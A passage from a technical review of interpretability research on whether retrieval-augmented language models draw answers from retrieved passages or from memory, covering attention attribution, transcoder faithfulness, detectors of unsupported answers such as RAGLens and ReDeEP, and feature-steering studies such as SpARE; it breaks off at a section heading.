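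Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of what is missing. Before a head attends to anything, it computes a score for each earlier token. The score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the query (where the head is collecting information) and the key (the token it might attend to):

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. If an SAE rewrites each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

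score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the query and the key, and the v's are their directions. A researcher can rank the feature pairs by the size of their terms. In the two-line guideline, the largest term might pair "reduced kidney function" at the query with "limit for reduced function" at the key. The researcher could then trace the "reduced kidney function" feature back to the patient's record, which would restore the missing link to passage 1. Kamath and colleagues also divide each edge among the heads that carried it, so researchers know which heads' scores to examine.

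On the history question, they found that the relevant heads tend to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. They tested this by weakening the feature on option B and adding it to A or C, and report that the results supported their account.

In another prompt, the model had to repeat the name Sally after a second mention of "Aunt". When the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the attention scores of about 3 to 10 per cent of heads, the model named other aunts instead. When they also held the remaining heads' attention fixed, they could change the answer by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, later heads compensate. The same could happen with retrieved passages, and then explaining one head's attention would not explain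 why the model used a passage.

The method explains scores, but softmax makes the attention each token gets depend on the other tokens' scores too. If the line for reduced kidney function scores 3 and the other line scores 1, the kidney line gets about 88 per cent of the attention divided between them. If the other line also scores 3, the kidney line gets 50 per cent, although its own score is the same. Explaining why the model attended mostly to one line therefore requires examining the lines that got less attention as well, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important ones.

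The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features, so Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. The drawback is that their edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, and the explanation of those steps may apply only to the prompt at hand. They also tried multitoken transcoders, which Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for Anthropic's interpretability research, describes as trained substitutes for attention layers. With these, errors built up from layer to layer.

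Other groups are working on the same gap:

- Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, break up the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few readable components, without needing a full dictionary of features.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead. After further training that made GPT-2's attention sparse, it took 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. An assistant's developer would have to deploy the retrained model for such graphs to describe what users get.
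- *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses sparse replacements for both attention and MLP layers. All of them explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the original layers' outputs, though the attention replacements did worse in the middle layers.
- Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, offer an interactive tool for investigating individual heads. This is useful because Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role in a single prompt and don't expect them to play only that role elsewhere.

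### When the replacement model disagrees with the original

Without error nodes, the replacement model's output often differs from the original model's. Using Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement matched the original's most likely next token about half the time. They tested only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

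Mao and colleagues report a match of 98.7 per cent for Qwen3 0.6B with per-layer transcoders. Their prompts come from a few fixed templates that lead straight into the required answer, so this result isn't evidence of progress from 50 per cent. The match also didn't help them find out how that model answers from retrieved facts. Switching off the ten features that recurred most often in the answering step changed the output barely more than switching off random ones. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference was 37 percentage points. Successfully replacing the MLP layers therefore doesn't guarantee that one can identify the features behind an answer. Some of the missing computation may be in the attention layers, which they did not trace.

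Error nodes force the local replacement model's output to match the original model's, so a more relevant test of a graph is whether the two models react to changes in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues altered activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. This is worrying for a dosing answer that depends on a long chain of steps from words in the record to the final number.

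In a more encouraging test on 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with what the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. But they kept attention fixed in both tests, so neither shows how well the predictions hold when attention can change.

Some of these checks are also easier to pass than they seem. With attention frozen, suppressing the kidney feature is almost certain to weaken "reduced-kidney limit applies", because the edge between them was computed from the same weights. A fall in the logit of "20" would be a more meaningful result. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative values to change an output, and when they tested groups of features, they usually picked the range of layers where the effect was largest. Such experiments are decent evidence that a feature pushes towards an answer, but much weaker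 evidence that a passage supplied 72 per cent of it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a useful check on how errors build up when transcoders replace MLP layers. It compares three tests: replacing one layer at a time, replacing all of them but giving each transcoder the original model's activations, and replacing all of them and letting the errors carry forward. If the transcoders exactly reproduced each layer's computation, the three tests would give similar results. The paper also reports that a method that decomposes the model's weights achieves a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than ordinary transcoders, though some of this advantage may come from training on the model's final output.

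### The right output by a different computation

A transcoder can closely match an MLP layer's output while computing it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a short note from Anthropic, shows how this can happen.

The "model" in the note is a single layer that returns the absolute value of each number in its input. It can do this with two ReLU neurons for each number:

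|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Olah trained transcoders to imitate this layer. On random inputs that were mostly zeros, they found almost exactly these neurons. He then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again in the training data. With p as 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that recognises p as a whole and outputs p:

contribution to output = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

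The original layer handles each number separately, including those in p, but the transcoder has memorised p as a whole. Training penalises active features, and the memorised version uses one where computing the three 1s separately uses three. Olah found that the memorised feature depends on both repetition and the sparsity penalty.

The two computations agree on p but not near it. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the new feature gives 3 − 2 = 1 on p, and so the correct output (1, 1, 1). If the third input drops to 0.5, the correct output is (1, 1, 0.5), but the feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph based on this feature would show the third input contributing to the first output, although it has no effect on that output in the original layer.

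Something similar could happen with stock sentences. If "reduce the dose in patients with renal impairment" occurs thousands of times in the training text, a transcoder might learn one feature for the whole sentence. The graph would then look as if the model had recognised a familiar phrase, even if it had combined the kidney finding with the rule. Nobody has shown this for a medical model, but the conditions for it seem common.

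Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the two computations respond to small changes. The layer's own Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, for the first three numbers, it is the first matrix below for the original layer and the second for the memorised feature:

| Original layer | Memorised feature |
|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

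"Jacobian matching" adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss, which is 6 in this example because six entries are off by 1. Computing the full matrices for a real model would take a lot of computation, so Olah compares their effect on random directions, which gives the same result on average up to a constant factor. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three individual numbers remained slightly distorted.

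The remedy may not work as well on a language model. Olah notes that a transcoder could improve its Jacobian match without changing its computation much, by learning features with large weights that are barely active. A perfect match may not be desirable either, because superposition blurs the real layer's Jacobian. He calls the note very preliminary. He also points out that a transcoder has to match the original after every layer, which limits how far its computation can diverge.

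### Long prompts and automatic labels

Retrieved passages make prompts long, and a graph takes more computation when more features are active. The Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder has about 235 active features per token, so a 4,000-token prompt would have roughly 940,000 before pruning. Each graph also explains only one output token, so tracing a whole paragraph would require many graphs.

For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues work backwards from the output, expanding the most influential nodes found so far until they reach a set number of nodes. They count unexplored nodes as errors. Mao and colleagues keep at most 4,096 features per graph. With either method, a passage that influences an answer through many weak contributions could lose much of its share of the attributed influence.

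Pruning involves the same trade-off on short prompts. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the default setting reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that reading each pruned graph takes a researcher one to two hours, which rules out routinely checking an assistant's answers by hand.

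GPT-5 mini did the work instead. It describes each feature from text that activates it, sorts the descriptions into supernodes and then revises the groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 test prompts that require one, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

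However, its labels were too coarse to capture how the model does arithmetic, which is a concern for doses and financial figures. The pipeline also doesn't use information about which token each feature belongs to. It could put a "20 mg" feature from the guideline in the same supernode as one from the patient's record, but tracing sources requires keeping the two separate. Adding the passage number to each feature's description would be easy to try.

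Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by fixed rules. They check where each feature is active on a few related prompts. One feature peaked on the word "is" in the original prompt and looked like a detector for that word. On the other prompts it peaked on various words just before "capital", so they labelled it as promoting "capital".

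They tested their groups by suppressing the features for one state and amplifying those for another, without freezing attention. The model switched to the other state's capital in 72.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.7 per cent for random features and 4.2 per cent for features chosen only for their influence in the graph. They searched for the best combination of groups and the best steering strength for each pair, so a single attempt would succeed less often. On questions about painters, the success rate was 18.9 per cent.

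These prompts are one sentence long and contain no documents. Yang and colleagues traced how a Gemma 3 model answers questions about images, but they still had human experts build the circuits because they consider this more accurate. Their work could matter for scanned records, which such a model reads as images. However, features on image tokens were hard to interpret, so they had to add maps of the regions the image encoder attended to.

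## Detection studies: features that predict unsupported answers

Building and reading an attribution graph takes too long to do for every answer an assistant gives. Detection studies instead examine thousands of answers and test whether the model's activations, as it processes each one, predict if the retrieved passages support it. Because these studies test whether passages support an answer, they offer only indirect evidence about where the answer came from.

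Most of this literature calls an unsupported answer a "hallucination", even if it is true. For example, if the assistant correctly recalls a drug's usual dose limit from parametric memory but the retrieved passages don't mention it, the claim counts as a hallucination.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) is the main study that uses SAEs to detect unsupported answers. It appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, and its detector is called RAGLens.

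### How RAGLens scores an answer

RAGLens needs an open model, an SAE for one of its layers, and a set of answers that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. It works like this:

1. Run the model on the question, the passages and the answer, and record the activation at the chosen layer for each token of the answer. For Llama 2 7B, the researchers used a layer about halfway up.
2. Turn each activation into feature values with the SAE's encoder. The SAE for Llama 2 7B has about 131,000 features.
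3. For each feature, keep only its highest value anywhere in the answer. This step, called max pooling, turns an answer of any length into a single list of 131,000 numbers.
4. Rank the features by mutual information with the labels and keep the top 1,000. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a feature's value reduces our uncertainty about the label.
5. Fit a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results.

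With z̄ for a feature's highest value and f for its curve, the last step gives:

log-odds of "unsupported" = β₀ + f₁(z̄₁) + f₂(z̄₂) + … + f₁₀₀₀(z̄₁₀₀₀)

The detector never looks at the features on the passages themselves. The passages affect the score only through the model's attention heads.

In Llama 3.1 8B, feature 22790 tends to be active around numbers and dates that the passages don't contain, and feature 17721 tends to be active on important words that the answer shares with the passages. Suppose the constant β₀ is −0.7, feature 22790 adds 1.5, feature 17721 subtracts 0.4, and the contributions of the other features cancel out. The log-odds that the answer is unsupported are then −0.7 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 0.4, a probability of about 60 per cent.

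A reviewer can see exactly how much each feature added to the detector's score and on which word the feature was most active. This faithfully explains the detector's decision, but not how the language model arrived at its answer.

### How much one rare feature reveals

Xiong and colleagues justify max pooling with a theorem about features that are rarely active. Let T be the number of tokens in an answer, π the share of answers that are unsupported, and p₁ and p₀ the chances that the feature is active on a given token of an unsupported and a supported answer. The average of p₁ and p₀ is p̄. If T × p̄ is much smaller than 1, the mutual information between the pooled feature and the label is approximately:

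I ≈ π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2) × T(p₁ − p₀)² / p̄

Suppose half the answers are unsupported, every answer has 100 tokens, and the feature is active on 0.2 per cent of tokens in unsupported answers and 0.05 per cent in supported ones. It will then appear at least once in about 18 per cent of unsupported answers (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) and 5 per cent of supported ones. Calculated exactly from these two percentages, the feature's presence gives about 0.033 bits of information about whether an answer is supported, compared with 1 bit for knowing the label for certain. The approximation gives nearly the same result.

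If the feature appears, the probability that the answer is unsupported rises from 50 to 79 per cent. But the feature is missing from 82 per cent of unsupported answers, and its absence lowers the probability only to 46 per cent. A single rare feature therefore provides little information about most answers, so a useful detector has to combine many features.

The theorem assumes that activations on different tokens are independent and that all answers are equally long. Real answers vary in length, and a longer answer gives every feature more chances to be active. A feature that is active on 0.1 per cent of tokens will appear in about 10 per cent of 100-token answers and 26 per cent of 300-token answers. If unsupported answers tend to be longer, such a feature would predict the label even if it were unrelated to unsupported claims. Comparing answers of similar length would be a simple way to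 check for this.

The theorem also doesn't show that max pooling is better than the alternatives, but an experiment gives some evidence that it is. On question answering with Llama 2 7B, the detector had an AUC of 0.88 with max pooling and 0.81 when it used only the answer's last token. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unsupported answer above a random supported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

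### How well it detects unsupported answers

The researchers used four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Answers written by |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Question answering, news summaries, and descriptions of businesses from structured data | A range of open and closed models; nearly 18,000 answers |
| Dolly (Accurate Context) | Question answering, summaries and information extraction, with a document checked for accuracy | Llama models, in this comparison |
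| AggreFact ("SOTA" subset) | Summaries | Older models such as T5, BART and PEGASUS |
| TofuEval (MeetingBank part) | Summaries of meetings on a given topic | Various language models |

They compared RAGLens with about twenty other detectors, including ReDeEP, which Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ReDeEP*. ReDeEP scores attention heads and MLP layers directly and doesn't need an SAE. Another, P(True), simply asks the language model whether a claim is true and reads off the probability of the answer "True". The AUCs were:

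| Detector | RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | Dolly, Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | Dolly, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.857 |
| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| P(True) | 0.709 | 0.619 | 0.850 | 0.642 |

RAGLens leads in every column, though by very little on Dolly with the larger model. The ReDeEP figures are identical to those in the original ReDeEP paper, so they probably don't come from a new run.

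A detector with an AUC of 0.84 can still give mostly false alarms when few answers are unsupported. On RAGTruth with Llama 2 7B, RAGLens had a balanced accuracy of 76 per cent, which is the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported answers. If it were 76 per cent accurate on both, and 100 of an assistant's 1,000 answers were unsupported, it would flag 76 of the unsupported answers and 216 of the supported ones, so about three in four warnings would be wrong.

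A second table in the same paper gives different RAGTruth AUCs of 0.881 for the 7B model and 0.867 for the 13B model. The first comparison uses only answers written by the same Llama model. The second appears to use answers by many models, which Llama then processes as if it had written them.

If Llama's features can be used to detect unsupported answers from another model, they must reflect a mismatch between the answer and the passages, since Llama played no part in producing the answer. Even when Llama did write the answer, the detector may be picking up the same mismatch and not the use of parametric memory. This matters for tracing because even a perfect mismatch detector would miss post-rationalisation, as when the assistant recalls the 20 mg limit and then cites the guideline.

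RAGLens does much worse on some kinds of text that it wasn't trained on. These are the AUCs for Llama 2 7B:

| Trained on | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Detectors trained on AggreFact do little better than chance on RAGTruth, and with the 13B model they score 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training on RAGTruth transfers better because it covers several tasks. Even within RAGTruth, a 7B detector trained on business descriptions scored only 0.54 on news summaries. A hospital would therefore need labelled answers from its own assistant, at least to test a detector and probably to train one.

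The researchers also asked each model to judge the answers in writing, with step-by-step reasoning. Llama 2's judgements were close to chance, and RAGLens did better in almost every case. The researchers conclude that models "know more than they tell". But RAGLens was trained on labelled examples and the models giving written judgements were not, so some of the gap may come from training. A fairer comparison is with a Llama 2 13B model fine-tuned on RAGTruth to judge answers. Its balanced accuracy on the 7B model's answers was 64 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for RAGLens.

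### Whether the sparse features matter

SAEs and transcoders worked about equally well. With Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE was slightly better on RAGTruth and TofuEval, and the transcoder on AggreFact. It made more difference whether the detector used feature values from before or after the activation function, the step that sets most of them to zero. Balanced accuracy was:

| Tool | Values used | RAGTruth | AggreFact | TofuEval |
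|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Before the activation function | 78.1% | 73.1% | 68.7% |
| SAE | After | 76.1% | 69.4% | 56.4% |
| Transcoder | Before | 77.8% | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| Transcoder | After | 75.9% | 73.7% | 62.0% |

The values from before the activation function were better in all six comparisons. In the earlier worked example, the feature "patient is a child" had an encoder result of −1.8, which the activation function set to zero. The detector apparently benefits from such discarded information, which fits poorly with the usual interpretation of SAEs, in which only the few active features describe what the model represents. The theorem about rarely active features doesn't explain the detector's best results, because the values from before the activation function are seldom exactly zero.

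Without the activation function, the encoder only computes weighted sums. RAGLens could therefore be using the SAE mainly for useful directions along which to measure the activation, whether or not a feature is active in the usual sense.

Xiong and colleagues applied the same selection and additive model directly to the raw activations of Llama 2 7B, without the SAE. Raw activations did about as well as SAE features when the detector kept many dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the performance of raw activations fell faster, especially on AggreFact and TofuEval. So the information is already in the raw activations, and the SAE concentrates it in fewer dimensions. This makes the detector easier to inspect but gives little reason to expect higher accuracy.

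*HalluSAE* (2026), a newer detector for language models in general, also relies on a small set of SAE features. It links some of its 100 features to particular kinds of error, such as shifted numbers and confused entities. This supports the idea that a few features can be informative, but it doesn't test the features RAGLens found.

### What the features respond to

Xiong and colleagues had GPT-5 write a label for feature 22790 from 24 examples. Using only the label, GPT-5 then predicted how active the feature would be on 24 new examples, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the real values. The feature also responded to text outside the benchmark. In one chat, a user supplied a transcript of a patient telling a doctor about a fever and a cough. The model's summary added that the symptoms had lasted two days, and the feature was strongly active there.

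A better test is to keep the answer fixed and edit the passages. The researchers did this for feature 37877 of Llama 3.1 8B, which they had labelled as detecting precise numbers that the passages don't support. One answer stated that sugar syrup reaches the "soft ball" stage at 245–250°F, but the passage gave that range for the "firm ball" stage. When they changed the passage to match the answer, the feature became much less active.

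In another case, an answer claimed that eligibility for a military medal went back to 1 January 2021. The article gave the day but not the year. The feature stayed active when the researchers added the year 2023 to the article, but its activation dropped when they added 2021. A third test, on a restaurant's Saturday closing time, showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the feature depends on the relation between the answer and the passage and doesn't just detect numbers. But the researchers tested only three examples, which they chose because the feature was highly active on them.

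In the syrup example, the feature also became less active when the researchers removed the passages altogether, even though nothing in the input then supported the number. They take this to suggest that the feature is specific to RAG. If so, it may miss an invented figure when the retriever returns nothing useful, and the detector would need other features for such cases.

### A feature that predicts invented numbers but does not cause them

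If feature 22790 is active when a model is about to invent a number, one might expect that switching it off would prevent the invention. The researchers tried this with unfinished sentences where the source gave no age or release date:

| Unfinished sentence | Feature set to −20 | Set to 0 | Set to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… age of" | 30 | 25 | an unspecified age |
| "… scheduled to be released in" | 2016 | the future | an unspecified time frame |

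The feature predicts invented details but doesn't cause them. Suppressing it didn't stop the model from inventing an age, and raising it made the model more careful. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness that a detail may be invented. A simpler description is that it activates where the text calls for a specific detail that the source lacks, and that at high values it pushes the model towards vague wording.

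A feature for opening hours in Llama 2 13B behaved similarly in one example. The source listed Monday's hours as "0:0-0:0", but the model generated an answer describing the restaurant as open from Monday to Sunday. When the researchers raised the feature to 20, the model copied Monday's entry instead.

The project's website, *RAGLens* (2026), concludes from these tests that the features "causally affect the faithfulness of model output". The tests show that large changes to a feature can alter what the model writes. But they cover four sentences, and the researchers do not report the effect of equally large changes to unrelated features. The researchers also note that some features become active only after the unsupported word has appeared, which is too late to prevent it. Later steering studies use many more examples and proper controls.

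### Asking the model to revise flagged answers

Because of these problems, the researchers mainly use RAGLens to ask for corrections. They took 450 answers that Llama 2 7B had written for RAGTruth and gave the model one of two kinds of feedback. The first told it that the answer contained hallucinations. The second also listed the words on which the relevant features had peaked. Human annotators and three language models then judged how many answers were still unsupported:

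| Judge | Answers judged | Original | Warning only | Warning and list of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 45 | 71% | 62% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 450 | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 450 | 38% | 36% | 34% |
| o3 | 450 | 64% | 60% | 59% |

The human result is less impressive than it looks, because unsupported answers fell only from 32 to 25. The automatic judges found falls of only 4 to 6 percentage points. The researchers don't report a condition in which the model received a list of random words, so we can't tell how much the choice of words mattered. An instruction to check specific details might have helped whichever details it named.

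The judges also disagreed about the same original answers, of which GPT-4o labelled 38 per cent unsupported and o3 labelled 64 per cent. Part of a detector's apparent error may therefore come from uncertainty about what counts as support, particularly for vague or partly correct claims.

The list of words still helps someone check an answer. In the dosing case, it might flag "40 mg" as suspicious. It would not show that passage 2 contradicts the figure or that the model recalled it from parametric memory, because RAGLens does not score individual passages. The reviewer would have to find the relevant passage by reading or with another method.

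### Scoring attention and MLP layers directly

ReDeEP tries to measure a model's use of passages separately from its use of memory. For each attention head, it calculates an external context score. It averages the model's final activations for the 10 per cent of context tokens that the head attends to most, then compares this average with the final activation of the token the model is writing. The score is high when the two are similar.

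For each MLP layer, it calculates a parametric knowledge score. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream just before and just after the layer, which gives two sets of probabilities for the next token. The score measures how far apart these are. ReDeEP then adds the parametric scores of selected MLP layers and subtracts the context scores of selected heads, with weights for each:

risk = α × (sum of parametric scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

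Sun, Zang and colleagues compared supported and unsupported answers in Llama 2 7B. Average context scores were higher for supported answers in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. MLP layers near the top of the model had higher parametric scores for unsupported answers. They conclude that unsupported answers occur when these MLP layers add too much parametric knowledge and the model uses the passages too little.

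In 77.5 per cent of the unsupported cases they examined, GPT-4o judged that the model had attended to the relevant part of the document, so they infer that the model lost the information afterwards. *CoDA*, a later study, instead emphasises that attention to the context weakens in the middle and later layers when the model writes unsupported tokens. Both could be true, since a model might attend mostly to the right sentence but too weakly for it to affect the answer.

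To test for causes, ReDeEP replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five MLP layers by ten. Both changes lowered the probability of supported answers more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did. The selected parts therefore matter when the model writes a supported answer, but ReDeEP didn't measure the effect on unsupported answers, so it doesn't show that these parts produce them.

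I also doubt that the parametric score measures memory. MLP layers do more than recall facts, and the score counts any change they make to the prediction. If an MLP layer combined "reduced kidney function" with the guideline's rule and raised the probability of "20", ReDeEP would count that step as parametric knowledge, even though the answer came entirely from the passages. With a transcoder, we can at least look at which features were involved.

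In the version of ReDeEP that works on chunks of text, most of the detection performance comes from the context score. With Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, the context score alone had an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.618 for the parametric score alone and 0.746 for both together. To compute the context score, ReDeEP finds the chunk of the document that an attention head attends to most and uses a separate embedding model to measure how similar it is to a chunk of the answer. Much of the score's success may therefore come from comparing texts, which doesn't require examining the language model. RAGAS, which has GPT-4o mini check each statement in an answer against the document, had an AUC of 0.729.

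The best choice of heads and layers also varied. For Llama 2 7B, the chunk version used seven heads and three MLP layers on Dolly but three heads and four MLP layers on RAGTruth, with different weights. The mechanism itself is unlikely to change that much between datasets, so the selection probably reflects the data as well as the model.

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had two Llama 3 models write long reports from up to 15 documents, and looked at the activations at each citation number. The MLP layers contributed more at correct citations than at incorrect ones, which seems to be the opposite of the earlier finding about whole answers. The researchers suggest that the model may be using its memory to confirm what it read. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because this one concerns only citation numbers and the measures differ. But a large MLP contribution clearly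 isn't a general sign of an unsupported answer. What distinguished correct citations also differed between the 3-billion-parameter model and the 8-billion-parameter one.

Dassen and colleagues count a citation as correct if the cited document supports the claim, so their detector would miss post-rationalisation too.

Several other detectors build on this work or look for similar signals without an SAE. *SEReDeEP* (2025) extends ReDeEP with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues) traces relevance backwards through the network and gives the resulting graph to a detector. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues) looks in the model's internal representations for conflicts between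 its answer and the context.

The study closest to a replication of ReDeEP is *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They calculated ReDeEP's two scores with Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, on questions about financial reports from the FinQA dataset. As in ReDeEP, unsupported answers had lower context scores and higher parametric scores in the later MLP layers. But they did not find ReDeEP's link between context scores and copying heads, so they trained a classifier on the scores of every head and layer, 476 in all.

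On Qwen's own answers, the classifier found 90 per cent of the unsupported ones, but 36 per cent of its warnings were false. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of error, was 74.7. GPT-5 scored 84.4 by reading only the context and the answer. Other language models helped produce the labels, which may have favoured GPT-5. Even so, a strong language model used as a judge is probably the best first option for anyone who only wants to know whether an answer is supported.

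The classifier did about as well on answers by GPT-4.1 mini, with an F1 score of 75.4, although it still used Qwen's activations. A firm that rents a closed assistant could therefore check its answers with a small open model. Tan and colleagues argue that an answer based on the passages should depend more on context than on memory, whichever model examines it. Their results support using Qwen to find unsupported answers. They can't show whether GPT-4.1 mini recalled those answers from its training, because Qwen's parametric score describes only what Qwen's own MLP layers do with the text.

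## Intervention studies: switching a model between passage and memory

A feature can predict what a model writes without causing it, as RAGLens's feature 22790 shows. Intervention studies change features during a run to see whether the model takes its answer from a different source. Most use a passage that conflicts with the model's parametric memory, so that the answer shows which one the model used.

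### How the experiments work

A typical study has four steps:

1. Give the model passages that contradict what it learned in training.
2. Separate the runs in which it gave the passage's answer from those in which it gave the remembered one.
3. Look for SAE features that differ between the two groups at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer starts.
4. Steer those features at that token on new questions, and count how many answers change.

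Many studies take their conflicts from NQ-Swap and Macnoise, two question-answering datasets. Each example pairs a passage containing the original answer with a copy that has a different answer in its place. In the dosing question, steering towards memory should change the answer from the guideline's 20 mg to the remembered 40 mg, and steering towards the passage should do the reverse.

The simplest way to find candidate features is a separation score:

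s = r_passage − r_memory

Each r is the share of a group's runs in which the feature is active. A feature that is active in 350 of 500 passage answers and 100 of 500 memory answers scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A negative score means that the feature is more common when the model answers from memory.

Steering then adds the feature's decoder direction d to the residual stream h, multiplied by a strength α that the researchers choose:

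h′ = h + αd

### SpARE

Later studies usually compare their results with SpARE, a method Zhao, Devoto and colleagues introduced in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024). They first trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether the passage contradicted the model's memory. Both the classifiers and the later steering worked best in the middle layers.

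SpARE selects the features with the highest mutual information with the source the model used. It counts a feature as a passage feature if its average activation is higher in passage answers, and as a memory feature otherwise. To steer towards memory, it removes passage features and adds memory features, but only up to their usual levels:

amount removed = min(current value, average in passage answers)

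amount added = max(average in memory answers − current value, 0)

Suppose a passage feature is at 1.5 and averages 2.0 in passage answers. SpARE removes 1.5, which leaves zero. If a memory feature is at 0.5 and averages 3.0 in memory answers, SpARE adds 2.5. It converts both changes into directions with the SAE's decoder, multiplies them by α and adds them to the residual stream, leaving the rest of the stream unchanged. Replacing the whole stream with the SAE's edited reconstruction instead reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct matters for these answers.

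The researchers tested SpARE on Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the percentage of NQ-Swap answers that exactly matched the intended answer. ActAdd is an earlier steering method that doesn't use an SAE. "Examples in prompt" means that the prompt included worked examples of following the intended source.

| Steered towards | Model | Unsteered | ActAdd | Examples in prompt | SpARE |
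|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Llama 3 8B | 26.6 | 37.9 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
| Memory | Llama 2 7B | 22.2 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 43.8 |
| Memory | Gemma 2 9B | 26.3 | 27.7 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| Passage | Llama 3 8B | 42.7 | 51.9 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Passage | Llama 2 7B | 41.7 | 47.5 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| Passage | Gemma 2 9B | 46.0 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

SpARE did best in every comparison, but putting a few examples in the prompt worked nearly as well in most of them. On Macnoise, SpARE got 87 to 92 per cent of answers to match the passage when steering towards it, but only 31 to 36 per cent to match memory when steering the other way. All the methods tested were less effective at steering models towards memory, which fits earlier findings that models tend to prefer the passage.

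### Steering a single feature

Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, steered one feature at a time in Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each question from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with either the right passage or an irrelevant one from Wikipedia, rather than swapping answers. They classed an answer as memory-based if the model gave it both with and without the passage and the passage didn't contain it. They classed an answer as passage-based if the model gave it only after they added the passage, replacing a different answer, and the passage contained it in full. The prompt also told the model to write "Unknown" if the passage contained nothing relevant, which let them study refusals.

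The researchers used 500 examples of each behaviour to find features, 100 to choose the best α for each feature, and 300 questions for each test. Only about 12 per cent of features had a nonzero separation score, and 99 per cent of those scored between −0.2 and 0.2. They mostly steered features that scored above 0.3 or below −0.3.

Many of these features made the model switch from memory to the passage nearly 100 per cent of the time. Randomly chosen features did much worse on average. Switching from the passage to memory succeeded less often. Xin and colleagues report those results only in a chart whose scale stops at about 60 per cent.

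Steering a model towards the passage could count as a success even if the resulting answer is wrong. In one of the researchers' illustrations, the question is which company used Saint Helena as an important port, and the model correctly recalls the East India Company. The passage mentions only the Royal Mail Ship that used to call at the island. If steering makes the model answer "Royal Mail Ship", that counts as a success, because the researchers required only that the answer share enough words with the passage.

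The way they sorted the answers also leaves another explanation open. Memory-based answers came mostly from runs with an irrelevant passage, while many passage-based answers came from runs with the right one. A feature could therefore score high because it tracks whether the passage is relevant rather than which source the model uses, though relevance probably affects the source.

### When "Unknown" became "NULL"

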